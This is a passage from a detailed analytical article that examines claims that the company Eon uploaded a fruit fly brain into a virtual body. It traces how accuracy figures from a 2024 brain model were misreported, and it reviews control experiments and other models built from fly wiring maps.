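Shiu and colleagues followed the 91% immediately with a lower score of 84%, which leaves out the activation screen. They concluded that a model like theirs can describe how a fly turns sensation into action "at least at a coarse level".

Wissner-Gross made his claim in early March. Barrientos, in *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, dates Eon's announcement to March 7, and a copy of the passage that Human Progress excerpted was on a discussion forum by March 8. In that passage, Wissner-Gross wrote that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". He attached the figure to the right model, but "motor behavior" is much broader than lifting the rostrum. Readers could not tell from this that the researchers had switched neurons on artificially or scored each result as a yes or a no.

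On March 8, Andregg used a different number and applied it to the virtual fly, writing that "the uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy with only 4 things". The four things were the connections between neurons, the strengths of those connections (based on the number of synapses), a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule.

That list describes the 2024 brain model. It leaves out the virtual body and the leg controllers, which the fly needs to walk, as well as the visual model and the links that Eon set by hand. So the list is good evidence that Andregg took the 91% from the paper. His conclusion that the wiring holds a lot of information even with a very simple neuron model is reasonable for the brain model, but it doesn't follow from anything Eon reported about the virtual fly.

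The founders' numbers apparently differ because they come from different scores in the same paper. The 91% matches the score for all 164 predictions, and the 95% is most likely the score for the activation screen alone. The gap therefore doesn't show whether adding a body made the simulation better or worse. Neither founder mentioned the 84%. Shiu, who worked at Eon by then, could have supplied either figure, but nobody at the company seems to have said publicly who chose them or why.

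In the same post, Wissner-Gross told readers that the video showed "not an animation" but "a copy of a biological brain" making a body move. Readers could easily assume that the 95% described the fly in the video.

### How the wording changed in news reports

That assumption appeared in print a week later, on March 15. In *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann (2026) wrote that the 2024 model "predicted the motor behavior of the simulated fly" with 95% accuracy. This can't be right, because the 2024 study had no simulated fly. Predicting a simulation's behavior also would not have tested the model against a real animal.

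Some later accounts still described the source correctly. *Science & Tech Frontiers* (2026), an article dated April 8, attributes the figure to the 2024 paper and applies it to "motor output", which is close to what Wissner-Gross wrote. It gives the brain model too much credit in another way, claiming that "no external code specifies the behavior" of the virtual fly, although Eon's own technical account describes hand-set links and trained controllers.

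The Gizmodo article is also from April, since it dates the March video to "last month". In it, Wright applied the 95% to the firing of virtual neurons and attributed the claim to Eon. That claim isn't in either founder's post or in Eon's technical account.

The mistake may come from two neighboring sentences in Wissner-Gross's post. The first lists "machine learning predictions of neurotransmitter identity" as part of the 2024 model, and the second gives the 95% figure. Someone who combined them could conclude that an AI algorithm was 95% accurate. This is plausible because Wright quotes from the post and gives the same rounded numbers of neurons and synapses, though someone at Eon could also have described the figure to Wright that way.

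On April 17, the news site NewsBytes reported that the simulation copied the behavior of real flies with 95% accuracy. NewsBytes was probably summarizing Gizmodo, because both mentioned electron-microscope data, AI algorithms and the 95% figure, though both could have worked from Eon's material. If it was summarizing Gizmodo, it changed the meaning of the figure again, from the firing of neurons to the behavior of the animal.

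Four days later, ISPR Presence News, a site about virtual experiences, reposted Tangermann's article. In an introduction, the site's editor wrote that the researchers had watched the model "match a real fly's behavior in a simulated world", but nobody had compared the model's behavior with a real fly's.

| Date (2026) | Source | What the figure supposedly measures | How this differs from the 2024 paper |
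|---|---|---|---|
| March 7 | Wissner-Gross, in Human Progress | 95%: motor behavior predicted by the 2024 model | Right model, but the screen tested only one movement |
| March 8 | Andregg | 91%: behavior of the uploaded fly | The score belongs to the model without a body |
| March 15 | Tangermann | 95%: motor behavior of the simulated fly | The study had no simulated fly |
| April 8 | *Science & Tech Frontiers* | About 95%: motor output of the 2024 model | Right model, but the screen tested only one movement |
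| April | Wright | 95%: firing of virtual neurons | The researchers did not score firing rates and expected them to be inaccurate |
| April 17 | NewsBytes | 95%: copying of real fly behavior | The researchers tested only feeding and antennal grooming |

The founders' wording made these errors likely. Neither founder said what counted as a correct answer, so each writer had to supply a definition. If the founders had said that the model correctly predicted, for 101 of 106 types of neuron, whether activating them lifts part of the feeding tube, the claim would have been much harder to misread.

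### Did Eon explain or correct the figures?

Eon's technical account of March 10 gives neither figure. In it, the company cautions that the results are not yet "a proof that structure alone is sufficient" to reproduce everything a fly does. This tones down the founders' broader claims, but Eon doesn't say where the 91% came from or that it doesn't apply to the virtual fly. Eon also hosts Andregg's announcement, which includes the 91% figure, on its website. The company appears never to have publicly explained or corrected either figure.

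At least one reader, commenting on Wissner-Gross's newsletter, The Innermost Loop, praised the 2024 study but called the 95% claim misleading, because the model covered only a couple of types of behavior "on a one input one output basis" and came nowhere near learning. This is mostly fair, though Shiu and colleagues also tested combinations of inputs, such as sugar with bitter, which produced some of their most interesting results.

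Both figures were still circulating nine months later. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post dated December 6, correctly gives 95% as a score for the 2024 model. But its summary applies the 91% to a simulated body that walks and grooms, much as Andregg did.

Nexithon Technologies also writes in the post that the 91% "is measured against a handful of observable behaviors", an explanation that Eon never gave. The writer meant this as a caveat, but it makes the figure sound as if it came from watching the virtual fly. A single blog post doesn't show how many people still believed the claim.

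The idea of an uploaded fly also persisted. In September, the release of a connectome covering a male fly's brain and nerve cord led to a wave of online stunts, including a virtual fly that played the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) still felt the need to say at the start of *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

### Objections to the "upload"

Most critics in March focused more on the word "upload" than on the percentages, but the 91% also caused confusion. In a Verge article reproduced by Techyes, a reporter who had spent much of a master's degree studying animal behavior wrote of the 91%, "I still don't really know what it's supposed to mean". The confusion is understandable because "behavior accuracy" is not a standard measure and Andregg did not mention the 164 predictions that would have given it a meaning. Alexander Bates, one of the scientists behind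 the 2024 paper, told The Verge that the virtual fly should be compared with real data using "clearly defined metrics".

Kenneth Hayworth, who had advised Eon, made one of the sharpest objections. He is president and co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation and takes uploading seriously as a goal. In a comment quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), he called himself a private adviser and said Eon had not followed his most important advice, which was not to declare that it had uploaded a fly "unless you had damn good evidence". Robin Hanson, another of Eon's advisers, reposted the comment.

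In a longer statement, Hayworth predicted that scientists would one day truthfully announce the upload of a fruit fly, and accused Eon of trying "to steal that future victory". The Mindplex writer agreed that "uploaded" was overhype, but replied that the experiment was still significant and worth celebrating. The two positions are compatible, because connecting a brain model to a virtual body can be useful even if the result is not an upload.

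The Carboncopies Foundation asks whether Eon's fly carries the memories of a particular individual, and argues that without them it is "a generic model, not an upload". The connectome does come from one fly, but nobody has shown that the model preserves anything that fly had learned. Andregg acknowledged that the virtual fly cannot form long-term memories. The Verge's reporter added that Eon had combined information from several animals, making it unclear which fly the company could have uploaded.

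The foundation also worries that the publicity could harm the field, and compares it to the 1989 press conference on cold fusion, which promised limitless energy and left a lasting stigma. It calls Futurism's article "entirely uncritical" for crediting the connectome with movements produced by the pre-programmed body. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since Eon built its system from published models that other people can run, and the dispute is mainly about what the company called the result.

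The brain model in Eon's fly includes estimates of neurotransmitters and connection strengths, though not direct measurements. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, therefore overstated his criticism when he told The Verge that the fly shows connections between cells but lacks details such as these.

### Eon's replies

Andregg stood by his claim when The Verge asked him about it. In his announcement, he had written of the fly, "We don't know what its experience is", but he now said that the group and its academic collaborators "think this fly is conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste. The design gives little support for this, because the programmers stimulate the taste neurons directly and, by Eon's account, the copied visual activity has little influence on what the fly does.

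After the reporter passed on the experts' criticism, Andregg conceded that the fly "isn't a perfect replica" and said Eon had never claimed it was. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept", he said. He described different levels of upload and said nobody yet knows how much biology an upload must capture.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* answers this well. If a model built from a connectome counts as a partial upload, then the 2024 brain model was already one, and so was the visual system model that Eon borrowed. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* illustrates the ordinary meaning of "upload" with a photo, where the file on the computer is the photo, not a rough sketch of it. By that standard, a partial upload would have to be a faithful copy of part of the fly's mind, and a simplified model of the whole brain would not qualify.

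Andregg's view that uploading comes in degrees is still defensible, because a copy of a brain could be more or less faithful and researchers do not know how much detail matters. But someone who holds that view needs to say which level a system has reached, and "We've uploaded a fruit fly" does not specify one. A reader could easily mistake the 91% for that level and think the upload was 91% complete.

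Shiu largely accepted the criticism. He told The Transmitter that part of the company's intention had been to present the work as "really exciting and cool" and no longer science fiction. He preferred the names "embodied model" and "digital twin". The first is clearer, because "digital twin" can suggest almost as much as "upload". Wright used "digital twin" in the Gizmodo article for something more than "a mere simulation".

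## Does the result depend on the fly's real wiring?

The brain model's response to sugar depends on the real wiring, because it almost always disappears when researchers scramble the connections. It is unknown whether Eon's virtual fly needs that wiring. Eon appears never to have published a test of its virtual body with a scrambled brain, and other groups have made virtual flies walk with the wrong wiring or none.

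The usual test is to replace the connectome with a control network, keep everything else the same, and rerun the experiment. If the control network does just as well, the result does not depend on the features of the real wiring that the control lacks.

### Scrambling the brain model

Shiu and colleagues ran this test on the response to sugar. They shuffled the strengths of the connections, keeping the same mix of strong and weak ones, and stimulated the sugar neurons at 100 Hz. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only one of 100 simulations with shuffled strengths.

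Nearly all the shuffled networks failed to respond to sugar, even though they used the same mix of connection strengths. This rules out the possibility that almost any network would respond at the weight per synapse the researchers had chosen.

Still, the control was fairly weak. Activity in the model spreads only where many inputs converge on the same neuron. Shuffling scatters the strong connections, so the activity probably died out soon after leaving the sugar neurons. A shuffled network could fail for that reason even if MN9's exact partners did not matter. Shiu and colleagues also don't mention choosing a new weight per synapse for the shuffled networks, and some of them might have responded at a higher weight.

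They concluded that the model's "predictive accuracy" depends on the real connection weights, but a test of one response can't support so broad a conclusion. They do not report repeating the activation screen with shuffled networks. If MN9 stayed silent in nearly all of those networks, a typical one would have scored no better than always answering "no".

Minnick and colleagues used a stricter shuffle on their connectome of the brain and nerve cord, simulating each neuron with the same rules as in the brain model. They randomly reassigned each neuron's partners but kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections, the strength of each outgoing connection, and its excitatory or inhibitory effect. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 200 Hz made MN9 fire at 1.9 Hz with the real wiring, but with the shuffled wiring MN9 did not fire at any stimulation rate.

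The effect of bitter taste depended on the specific wiring too. Stimulating the bitter neurons at 100 Hz lowered MN9's firing to 0.76 Hz. When the researchers shuffled only the bitter neurons' outgoing connections, MN9 fired at 1.93 Hz, as if there were no bitter taste. The same was largely true of the Ir94e neurons.

These results support the brain model's account of feeding, although the response to sugar was weak. At 100 Hz, the rate Shiu and colleagues used for calibration, sugar did not activate MN9 in this connectome. Stimulating LC10a, a type of visual neuron, activated its target with both the real and the shuffled wiring, so that result did not depend on the fly's real wiring.

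### What a control network should keep

Control networks differ in how much of the original they keep, which affects what a researcher can conclude. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, compared the 3,013 neurons of a fly larva's brain with 1,000 rewired copies. Each copy preserved every neuron's number of connections and its total output. The copies reproduced the overall level and pattern of the response, but only the exact wiring sent each input to the right place. The feeding tests mostly test this kind of routing, such as which tastes reach MN9, so it makes sense that their results depend on the wiring.

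Walking depends less on the exact wiring, at least in its basic rhythm. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated the leg circuits of the nerve cord from two connectomes. They compared each with six kinds of rewired network, each preserving more of the original structure than the last. To make the comparison fair, they tried the same 132 combinations of settings on each rewired network and used the best.

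Many rewired networks produced a walking-like rhythm, and in one of the two connectomes, 19 of 40 had a stronger rhythm than the real network. Rhythmic leg signals alone therefore don't show that a simulation depends on the fly's real wiring. The real wiring was clearly better at making muscles that pull a joint in opposite directions take turns, as they should. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the two real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired networks scored 0.14 and 0.08.

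One of their failed tests is a warning for anyone scoring predictions about neurons. The researchers took 12 groups of related neurons known to extend or bend the leg and tested whether the model could predict which movement each group causes. The model predicted seven correctly with the real wiring and between four and ten with rewired networks. A simple rule based only on each group's neurotransmitter was correct for nine. The rewired networks kept the original neurotransmitters, so they still contained most of the information needed to make the predictions.

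Shuffling can also add direct connections that are rare in the real connectome. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) used a compressed FlyWire connectome and simulated animals that evolved to find food by smell. In the real connectome, only 0.012% of the output from the smell neurons goes directly to the descending neurons. After two standard kinds of shuffling, the share was more than 10%. When Park added these direct connections to the real connectome, the animals did better in all ten repetitions. A shuffled brain could therefore match or beat the real one because of the connections that shuffling added.

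### A worm's nervous system in a fly's body

*The digital sphinx*, by Bingni Brunton, Elliott Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington, is the best-known demonstration that a virtual fly's walking may depend little on its brain. They connected a simulated nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to a virtual fly and trained the combination to walk.

According to The Transmitter, Eon approached Brunton and John Tuthill, another member of the team, in early 2025 about a collaboration that never happened. The team started its own project that December and hurried to finish a preprint after Eon's video came out.

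The worm has 302 neurons, fewer than the motor neurons that control a fly's legs. The researchers set the strengths of its connections from synapse counts and their signs from neurotransmitters, much as Shiu and colleagues did for the fly. They then left the worm's network fixed.

The virtual fly has 148 sensors that measure the positions and movements of its legs and body. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, without training this link either. They trained only the decoder, an artificial neural network that turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs. They used deep reinforcement learning, rewarding the decoder for reproducing the recorded joint movements of real walking flies.

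The combined worm-and-fly model walked well. The researchers describe its joint movements and leg coordination as "highly realistic", and their example traces follow the recorded flies closely, but they give no overall score. They call the model scientifically meaningless because worms wriggle and have no legs. Even the regular cycles of activity in the worm's neurons came from rhythmic signals sent by the fly's stepping legs.

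### Why training can hide a bad brain

To make the body walk, the decoder has to push each joint in the right direction at each point in the step, and the right direction depends on where the legs are. The body's sensors supply that information, and the worm's neurons pass it on in a jumbled form. As long as different leg positions produce different patterns of activity, the decoder can learn to turn each pattern into the right push. The network in the middle only has to preserve enough information about the legs, and doesn't have to compute anything about walking.

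Engineers use this effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a random network untrained and train only the layer that reads its activity. Brunton and her colleagues argue that a random network could have worked as well as the worm's connectome. They are probably right, but they did not test it.

That gap was a main complaint in the reviews that the journal eLife published with *The digital sphinx* in August 2026. One reviewer asked the team to replace the connectome with a random network, a shuffled connectome or another simple system. The reviewer added that much of the research on simulated animals lacks such controls, and that imitating a short stretch of behavior may be easy.

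Another reviewer pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have used a real rhythm-generating circuit in the worm. A third doubted, for similar reasons, that the model was entirely meaningless, and suspected that a worm's connectome would do worse at tasks such as visual navigation. This reviewer also asked how the team could have recognized a meaningless model if its brain had come from a fly. The published version does not answer this question. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim "solid" but wanted more analysis and a fuller description of the methods.

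If any network with a suitable rhythm can learn to drive a fly's legs, as the rhythm objection holds, the walking in Eon's video is still weak evidence that the simulated brain is right. The objection does limit what the worm experiment can show about other behaviors, such as feeding and grooming, which depend on recognizing a particular stimulus.

How much of this applies to Eon depends on how the company linked the brain to the body. Eon says it set the links by hand, but The Transmitter reports that it trained them. If the links were set by hand, the virtual fly feeds only if MN9 fires, and MN9 almost never fired in the shuffling test by Shiu and colleagues. If they were trained, the worm experiment is a much closer comparison.

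Srinivas Turaga told the magazine that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. That seems right, even with hand-set links, because the walking controllers need only two numbers. A random network probably wouldn't produce feeding, though, unless someone trained or adjusted the links for that network.

### Training the fly's own connectome to walk

Jin, Zhu and two colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing compared the fly's connectome with random wiring in a trained system. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), they turned the FlyWire connectome into a controller called FlyGM. This is not Eon's work, and the paper dates from February 2026, a month before Eon's video. The two projects are easy to confuse because both connect the FlyWire brain to a virtual body, but FlyGM uses a different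 body and is a trained network, not a simulation of spiking neurons.

In FlyGM, each neuron is a point in a graph and holds 32 numbers. At each step, the neuron updates its numbers using those of the neurons that connect to it, weighted by synapse count. The connections stay fixed, but training sets the update rule, a set of properties for each neuron, and the layers that link the network to the body's sensors and joints. The researchers first trained FlyGM to imitate an existing artificial controller, then improved it with reinforcement learning.

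Three other networks went through the same training as FlyGM. One was a rewired connectome in which each neuron kept its number of connections. Another had the same number of neurons and connections, but the connections were placed entirely at random. The last was an ordinary artificial neural network with no fly wiring. The table gives the average error in the virtual fly's orientation, in degrees, at different speeds and rates of turning. It also includes a version of FlyGM in which every connection has the same strength.

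| Network | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| FlyGM, equal connections | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random graph | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

FlyGM had the smallest error of the four trained networks in every condition. The comparison with the rewired connectome slightly favors FlyGM, because the researchers gave all connections in the rewired and random graphs the same strength. The equal-strength version of FlyGM is a fairer match, and its error was still about two to three degrees smaller than the rewired connectome's. So the real wiring seems to help this kind of network learn to walk.

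But the rewired connectome and the ordinary network also learned to follow the path. During straight walking, their orientation error was about two to three degrees larger than FlyGM's, a difference that someone watching a video would probably not notice.

FlyGM also worked even though Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, a doubtful assumption that had made the brain model's feeding predictions much worse. Removing all the signs and synapse counts, as in the equal-strength version, hardly affected straight walking. Training evidently made up for the difference, so good walking does not show that signals travel through FlyGM as they do in a fly.

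Small advantages for a connectome can also come from the way an experiment is set up. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a model of the fly's visual system to detect the direction of motion. The connectome and a random graph performed almost the same when both networks started from the same untrained settings. When both started from settings already trained on the connectome, the connectome's error after five training steps was 0.514, against 0.698 for the random graph.

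That result covers only the first ten steps of training, so it does not show which network would eventually perform better. Dhiman's stricter control also kept at least two-thirds of the real wiring, because it was scrambled with 250,000 swaps that each changed two of about 1.5 million connections.

### Virtual flies that play video games

The same problem appeared in the online stunts of September 2026, when people showed "fly brains" playing Beat Saber, running Doom and controlling a robot. Mineault looked at how they worked and concluded that most of those with available code did not show a full path from sensation to movement.

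In Beat Saber, a player slices blocks in time with music. The fly version failed a simple control test, playing a different track. Its developer said it was trained too heavily on a single track and could not play others, and it made little use of what the virtual fly saw. It had probably learned something close to a fixed sequence of movements.

Other projects trained a flexible program to read the connectome's activity, or adjusted the connectome itself during training. In those cases, Mineault wrote, "the connectome is beside the point". He liked the stunts as a way to interest people in neuroscience, but thought getting a complete loop to work with an intact connectome was still a research problem.

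### A shuffled brain in an untrained fly

Minnick and colleagues have published the closest test to the one Eon needs. Their simulated fly uses the same NeuroMechFly body as Eon's, and they wrote the links between brain and body by hand. Flies with the real wiring reached 95% of the odor sources, flies with rewired brains reached 18%, and a simulated walker that moved at random reached 7%.

This evidence for the wiring is weaker than it looks, because another of the researchers' experiments shows that the wiring had to contribute little to steering. A hand-written rule steers the fly, and the brain supplies only one number, for how attractive the odor is. That number averaged 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with rewired brains. In an arena with three sources, flies with rewired brains reached an average of 0.10 sources. When the researchers replaced the brain's number with a fixed value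 of 1.44, the same flies reached an average of 2.55.

The scale of that number also favored the real connectome. The researchers chose the scale so that the real network would average about 1.44, then used the same scale for the rewired networks. If they had set it separately for each rewired network, the weak signal might have become strong enough to guide the fly. A shuffled control can therefore make a connectome look essential even when a constant could replace it, so the connectome should also be compared with a simple rule.

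### The controls Eon would need to publish

Eon could settle much of the argument by replacing the virtual fly's connectome with other "brains" while keeping the body, controllers and sensory signals the same.

| Replacement brain | What it preserves | What it would mean if the fly did equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled connectome | Each neuron's number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits | The exact wiring is unnecessary |
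| Random network | The number of neurons and connections | Almost nothing about the fly's wiring is necessary |
| Short script | Nothing | A few rules are enough for the task |

The script matters most if the real connectome outperforms the shuffled ones, because that result alone would not show that the task needs a brain.

To make the comparison fair, Eon should put as much effort into adjusting the weight per synapse and the hand-set links for each replacement as it did for the real connectome. It should use many shuffled networks, since a single one might work or fail by luck. Some should preserve the number of direct connections from sensory to output neurons, to avoid the shortcuts that Park found.

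Eon could also record the commands from one run and replay them after moving the food. When Minnick and colleagues replayed leg commands with their fly starting at a different angle, it reached only 2% of the odor sources, compared with 94% when its senses were working. If Eon's fly depends on its senses, a replay should fail in the same way.

This would not need unusual computing power. At the speed Shiu and colleagues reported, simulating 20 seconds of activity in each of 100 shuffled brains would take about a week on one processor thread, or less than half a day on 16 threads.

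## How does the score compare with those of other models built from fly wiring maps?

The 95% is about as high as the best scores of other fly models, but each score measures something different, so we can't use them to rank the models. The closest score is 94%, from a model of the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained a network to detect motion, then checked whether its neurons respond to light as real ones do. Their best network matched real neurons for 30 of 32 types.

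Some studies have no percentage to compare. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (2025), Pugliese, Chou and colleagues simulated part of the nerve cord to find neurons that make the legs move rhythmically. They followed up on two promising types of neuron in living flies, which is too few for a meaningful score.

| Model | Circuit | What was fitted | What was predicted | Ground truth | Score |
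|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakaria and de Bivort | 60 neurons of the heading circuit | Synapse strengths, by hand | How activity moves around the circuit | Earlier calcium imaging | All 5 known features, judged by eye |
| Shiu and colleagues | Whole brain, 127,400 neurons | One weight per synapse | Which of 106 types lift the rostrum | Optogenetic activation in flies | 101 of 106 (95%) |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | 64 types of visual neuron | 734 parameters, by training on motion detection | Whether 32 types prefer light or dark | Published recordings | 30 of 32 (94%) for the best network, 32 of 32 for the median of many |
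| Pugliese and colleagues | Front-leg circuits of the nerve cord, 4,604 neurons | Nothing; parameters drawn at random | Which descending neurons drive rhythmic leg movement | Optogenetic activation of two types | Both moved the legs rhythmically |
| Minnick and colleagues | Brain and nerve cord, 172,433 neurons | Nothing; constants copied from the brain model | Whether 15 known pathways work | Earlier experiments in flies | 7 of 15 (47%) |

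### A network trained to see motion

A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, each with a column of neurons behind it. The columns have much the same neuron types and wiring, so Lappalainen and colleagues could fill in the parts nobody had mapped. They used partial wiring maps containing 1,801 neurons to work out a standard pattern of connections among 64 types, then repeated it across 721 columns. The finished network has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

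Its neurons do not spike. Many neurons in the early visual system signal with gradual changes in voltage, so the model passes on a signal that grows with the sending neuron's voltage. The strength of a connection is

strength = α × sign × number of synapses

where the sign is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition. The brain model works in much the same way, but it has a single α, the weight per synapse, for the whole brain. The visual model has 604 of them, one for each type-to-type connection. It also has 65 resting voltages and 65 time constants, because the researchers split one very large type, CT1, into two parts. That makes 734 free parameters. The signs came mostly from data on which genes each cell type uses, not from a program that reads transmitters off the images.

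To set the parameters, the researchers trained the network on 23 sequences from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate the speed and direction of motion in each part of the picture. A second, smaller network computed the estimate from the simulated neurons' activity. It received that activity at only one instant at a time, so the simulated neurons had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings from flies.

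The researchers repeated this 50 times, which gave them 50 networks with the same wiring but different parameters. They then compared the predictions with 26 published studies of real neurons.

One comparison used flashes of light and dark. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when the scene gets brighter (ON cells), and others when it gets darker (OFF cells). For each type, the researchers calculated

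index = (response to light − response to dark) / (response to light + response to dark)

A positive index means an ON cell and a negative index means an OFF cell. Earlier experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types was ON or OFF. The network that was best at detecting motion got 30 of them right, and the median index across the networks had the correct sign for all 32. Random guessing would get at least 30 right about once in eight million tries.

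Like the activation screen, this score counts yes-or-no answers, and training contributed little to it. Networks with random parameters but the real wiring and signs still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately. These predictions got worse when the researchers withheld the signs and had the networks learn them in training. The brain model's predictions also depended on the right signs.

Training mattered much more for predicting which cells are sensitive to direction. T4 and T5 neurons are the first in the fly's visual system to respond to motion in particular directions. Each type has four subtypes, one for each direction. In tests with edges moving in 12 directions, the trained networks correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. They also correctly predicted that nine cell types that feed into T4 and T5 are not sensitive to direction.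 Networks with random parameters made poor predictions about direction.

Lappalainen and colleagues scored these predictions by correlating each predicted response curve with the measured one. They tried six speeds of movement and kept the highest correlation, which is somewhat generous. Across the 50 networks, those that detected motion better also tended to predict direction sensitivity better, with a correlation of 0.60. Performance on the task is therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to which network to trust.

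The subtype T4c, which responds to upward motion in living flies, shows why. It did the same in some of the networks, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preferred direction in a third group. The average error on the motion task was 5.297 for the networks with the correct direction and 5.316 for those with the opposite one, a difference of less than 0.4%. Networks with the same wiring and nearly the same error can thus give opposite predictions about a single neuron. The networks with the wrong direction also had swapped ON and OFF preferences in two neuron types that inhibit T4c, so recording from one of those types would be enough to rule out these networks.

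The model also predicts the time course of a response, which the brain model's tests did not score. The researchers simulated a flash of light at a single facet of the eye and compared the responses of the model's main motion-pathway neurons with recordings from real neurons. Averaged across the best group of networks, the model correctly predicted which cells respond briefly and which respond for longer, but it got the direction of Tm4's response to light wrong.

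HHMI Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* (2024) says the simulation can predict the activity of every neuron in the circuit, and mentions more than 450 pages of predictions. The model does produce a prediction for every neuron, but about half of the neuron types had no known ON or OFF preference to check against, so many of the predictions are hypotheses.

Later recordings are a reason for some caution. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin compared connectome-based predictions with the responses of neurons in the medulla, a part of the visual system with at least 100 cell types. According to The Transmitter, the simulations were largely right about what a cell reacts to, such as light or dark spots, but missed other properties. The recordings did not show that physically larger neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field, an assumption built into many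 models. Cell types that shared some wiring did not necessarily respond alike.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when their method should work, using artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They hid each network's connection strengths and trained a copy with the same wiring to do the same task. When neurons had only 10% of the possible connections, activity in the copy matched the original with a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding rough measurements of connection strength raised it above 0.9 in every case. The result at 10% is encouraging because brains are sparsely connected, but the test covered only artificial networks whose neurons followed exactly the same equations as those in the copies.

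### Earlier models

Kakaria and de Bivort built their model of the heading circuit in 2017, before an electron-microscope map of the adult brain was available. They inferred the circuit's wiring from light-microscope images, assuming a connection wherever one neuron's output branches overlapped another's input branches.

The circuit represents the direction the fly is facing as a patch of activity, or "bump", on a ring. Neighboring neurons excite each other, and other neurons inhibit the whole ring, so only one bump remains. Calcium imaging had shown five features of this bump: it appears at the position of a landmark, persists in the dark, settles on one of two identical landmarks, occasionally switches to the other, and slides or jumps when the landmark moves.

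The simulation reproduced all five. The researchers had adjusted the synapse strengths by hand to get a working bump, and they knew what they were looking for, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of something new. But the bump also appeared over a wide range of strengths, and even with neurons that do not spike, so the arrangement of the connections probably matters more than the fine details. Researchers could also use the model to suggest what would happen if someone artificially activated part of the ring, but not to predict exact firing rates or what the fly would do with its sense of direction.

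Larger connectomes also let researchers trace paths without simulating neurons. They did this with the hemibrain, a map of about half of an adult female's brain, and with the connectome of the larva. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) gives the hemibrain's size as 25,000 neurons and 21 million connections.

Path tracing starts with a set of neurons, such as those that detect odors. At each step, the program adds neurons that receive enough of their input from those it has already reached. The number of steps needed to reach a neuron is a rough measure of its distance from the senses. The method can show which sensory signals could reach a given neuron and in what order, but not how strongly the neuron responds or whether it fires. In its simplest form, it also ignores the difference between excitation and inhibition.

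To measure how much this leaves out, Minnick and colleagues stimulated the smell neurons of their spiking model and compared the order in which other neurons fired with the order from path tracing. The two orders agreed moderately well (rank correlation 0.59). But only 6,775 neurons fired, which was 4% of those the tracing had reached, so the tracing must have reached at least 150,000 of the 172,433 neurons. With a looming object, the correlation was 0.58 and only 2% of the traced neurons fired. Path tracing is therefore useful for working out the order in which neurons fire, but poor at identifying which ones do.

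*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports that activity in a mathematical model of the adult brain stayed mostly within small groups of neurons, even though short paths join almost any two neurons. Stimulating one group had little effect on the rest.

### Finding the rhythm of walking

The nerve cord poses a different problem because its circuits have to turn a steady command into a repeating movement. Pugliese and colleagues simulated the part that controls the front legs. Their model tracks each neuron's firing rate, not its individual spikes, and gives every neuron four properties: its sensitivity to input, its threshold for responding, its maximum firing rate, and how quickly it reacts. Nobody had measured these 18,416 values, so the researchers drew them at random from plausible ranges, ran the simulation many times, and looked for results that recurred across runs.

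They activated each of 933 excitatory descending neurons in turn and scored the rhythm of the leg motor neurons from 0 to 1. Of the 933, 184 gave no usable result, 455 scored zero, and 37 scored above 0.5. Two of the highest-scoring types were DNg100, the walking neuron that Sapkal and colleagues call BDN2, and DNb08, whose role was unknown.

When the researchers activated DNb08 with light in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, as the model had predicted. The model also predicted that stimulating DNg100 harder would produce a faster rhythm, and in seven headless flies, brighter light did produce faster steps. The simulated rhythm was also close to the 7 to 15 steps per second of a walking fly, but its speed depended on the range of time constants the researchers had chosen, so this match is weaker evidence.

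To find the source of the rhythm, the researchers silenced neurons one by one and kept only those the rhythm needed. In 62.1% of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons. That percentage measures how consistently the procedure produced the same result, not how often the model is right about flies. With a second connectome, from a female, 70.4% of attempts ended with a circuit of four neurons, two of which were also in the first circuit.

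An independent team traced connections from descending neurons known to start or stop walking and found a five-neuron circuit. According to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*, only one of the five is in the three-neuron circuit, and two are in the circuit that DNb08 drives. This overlap partly supports the model. The other team's circuit may also help explain why the simulation failed to coordinate the left and right legs.

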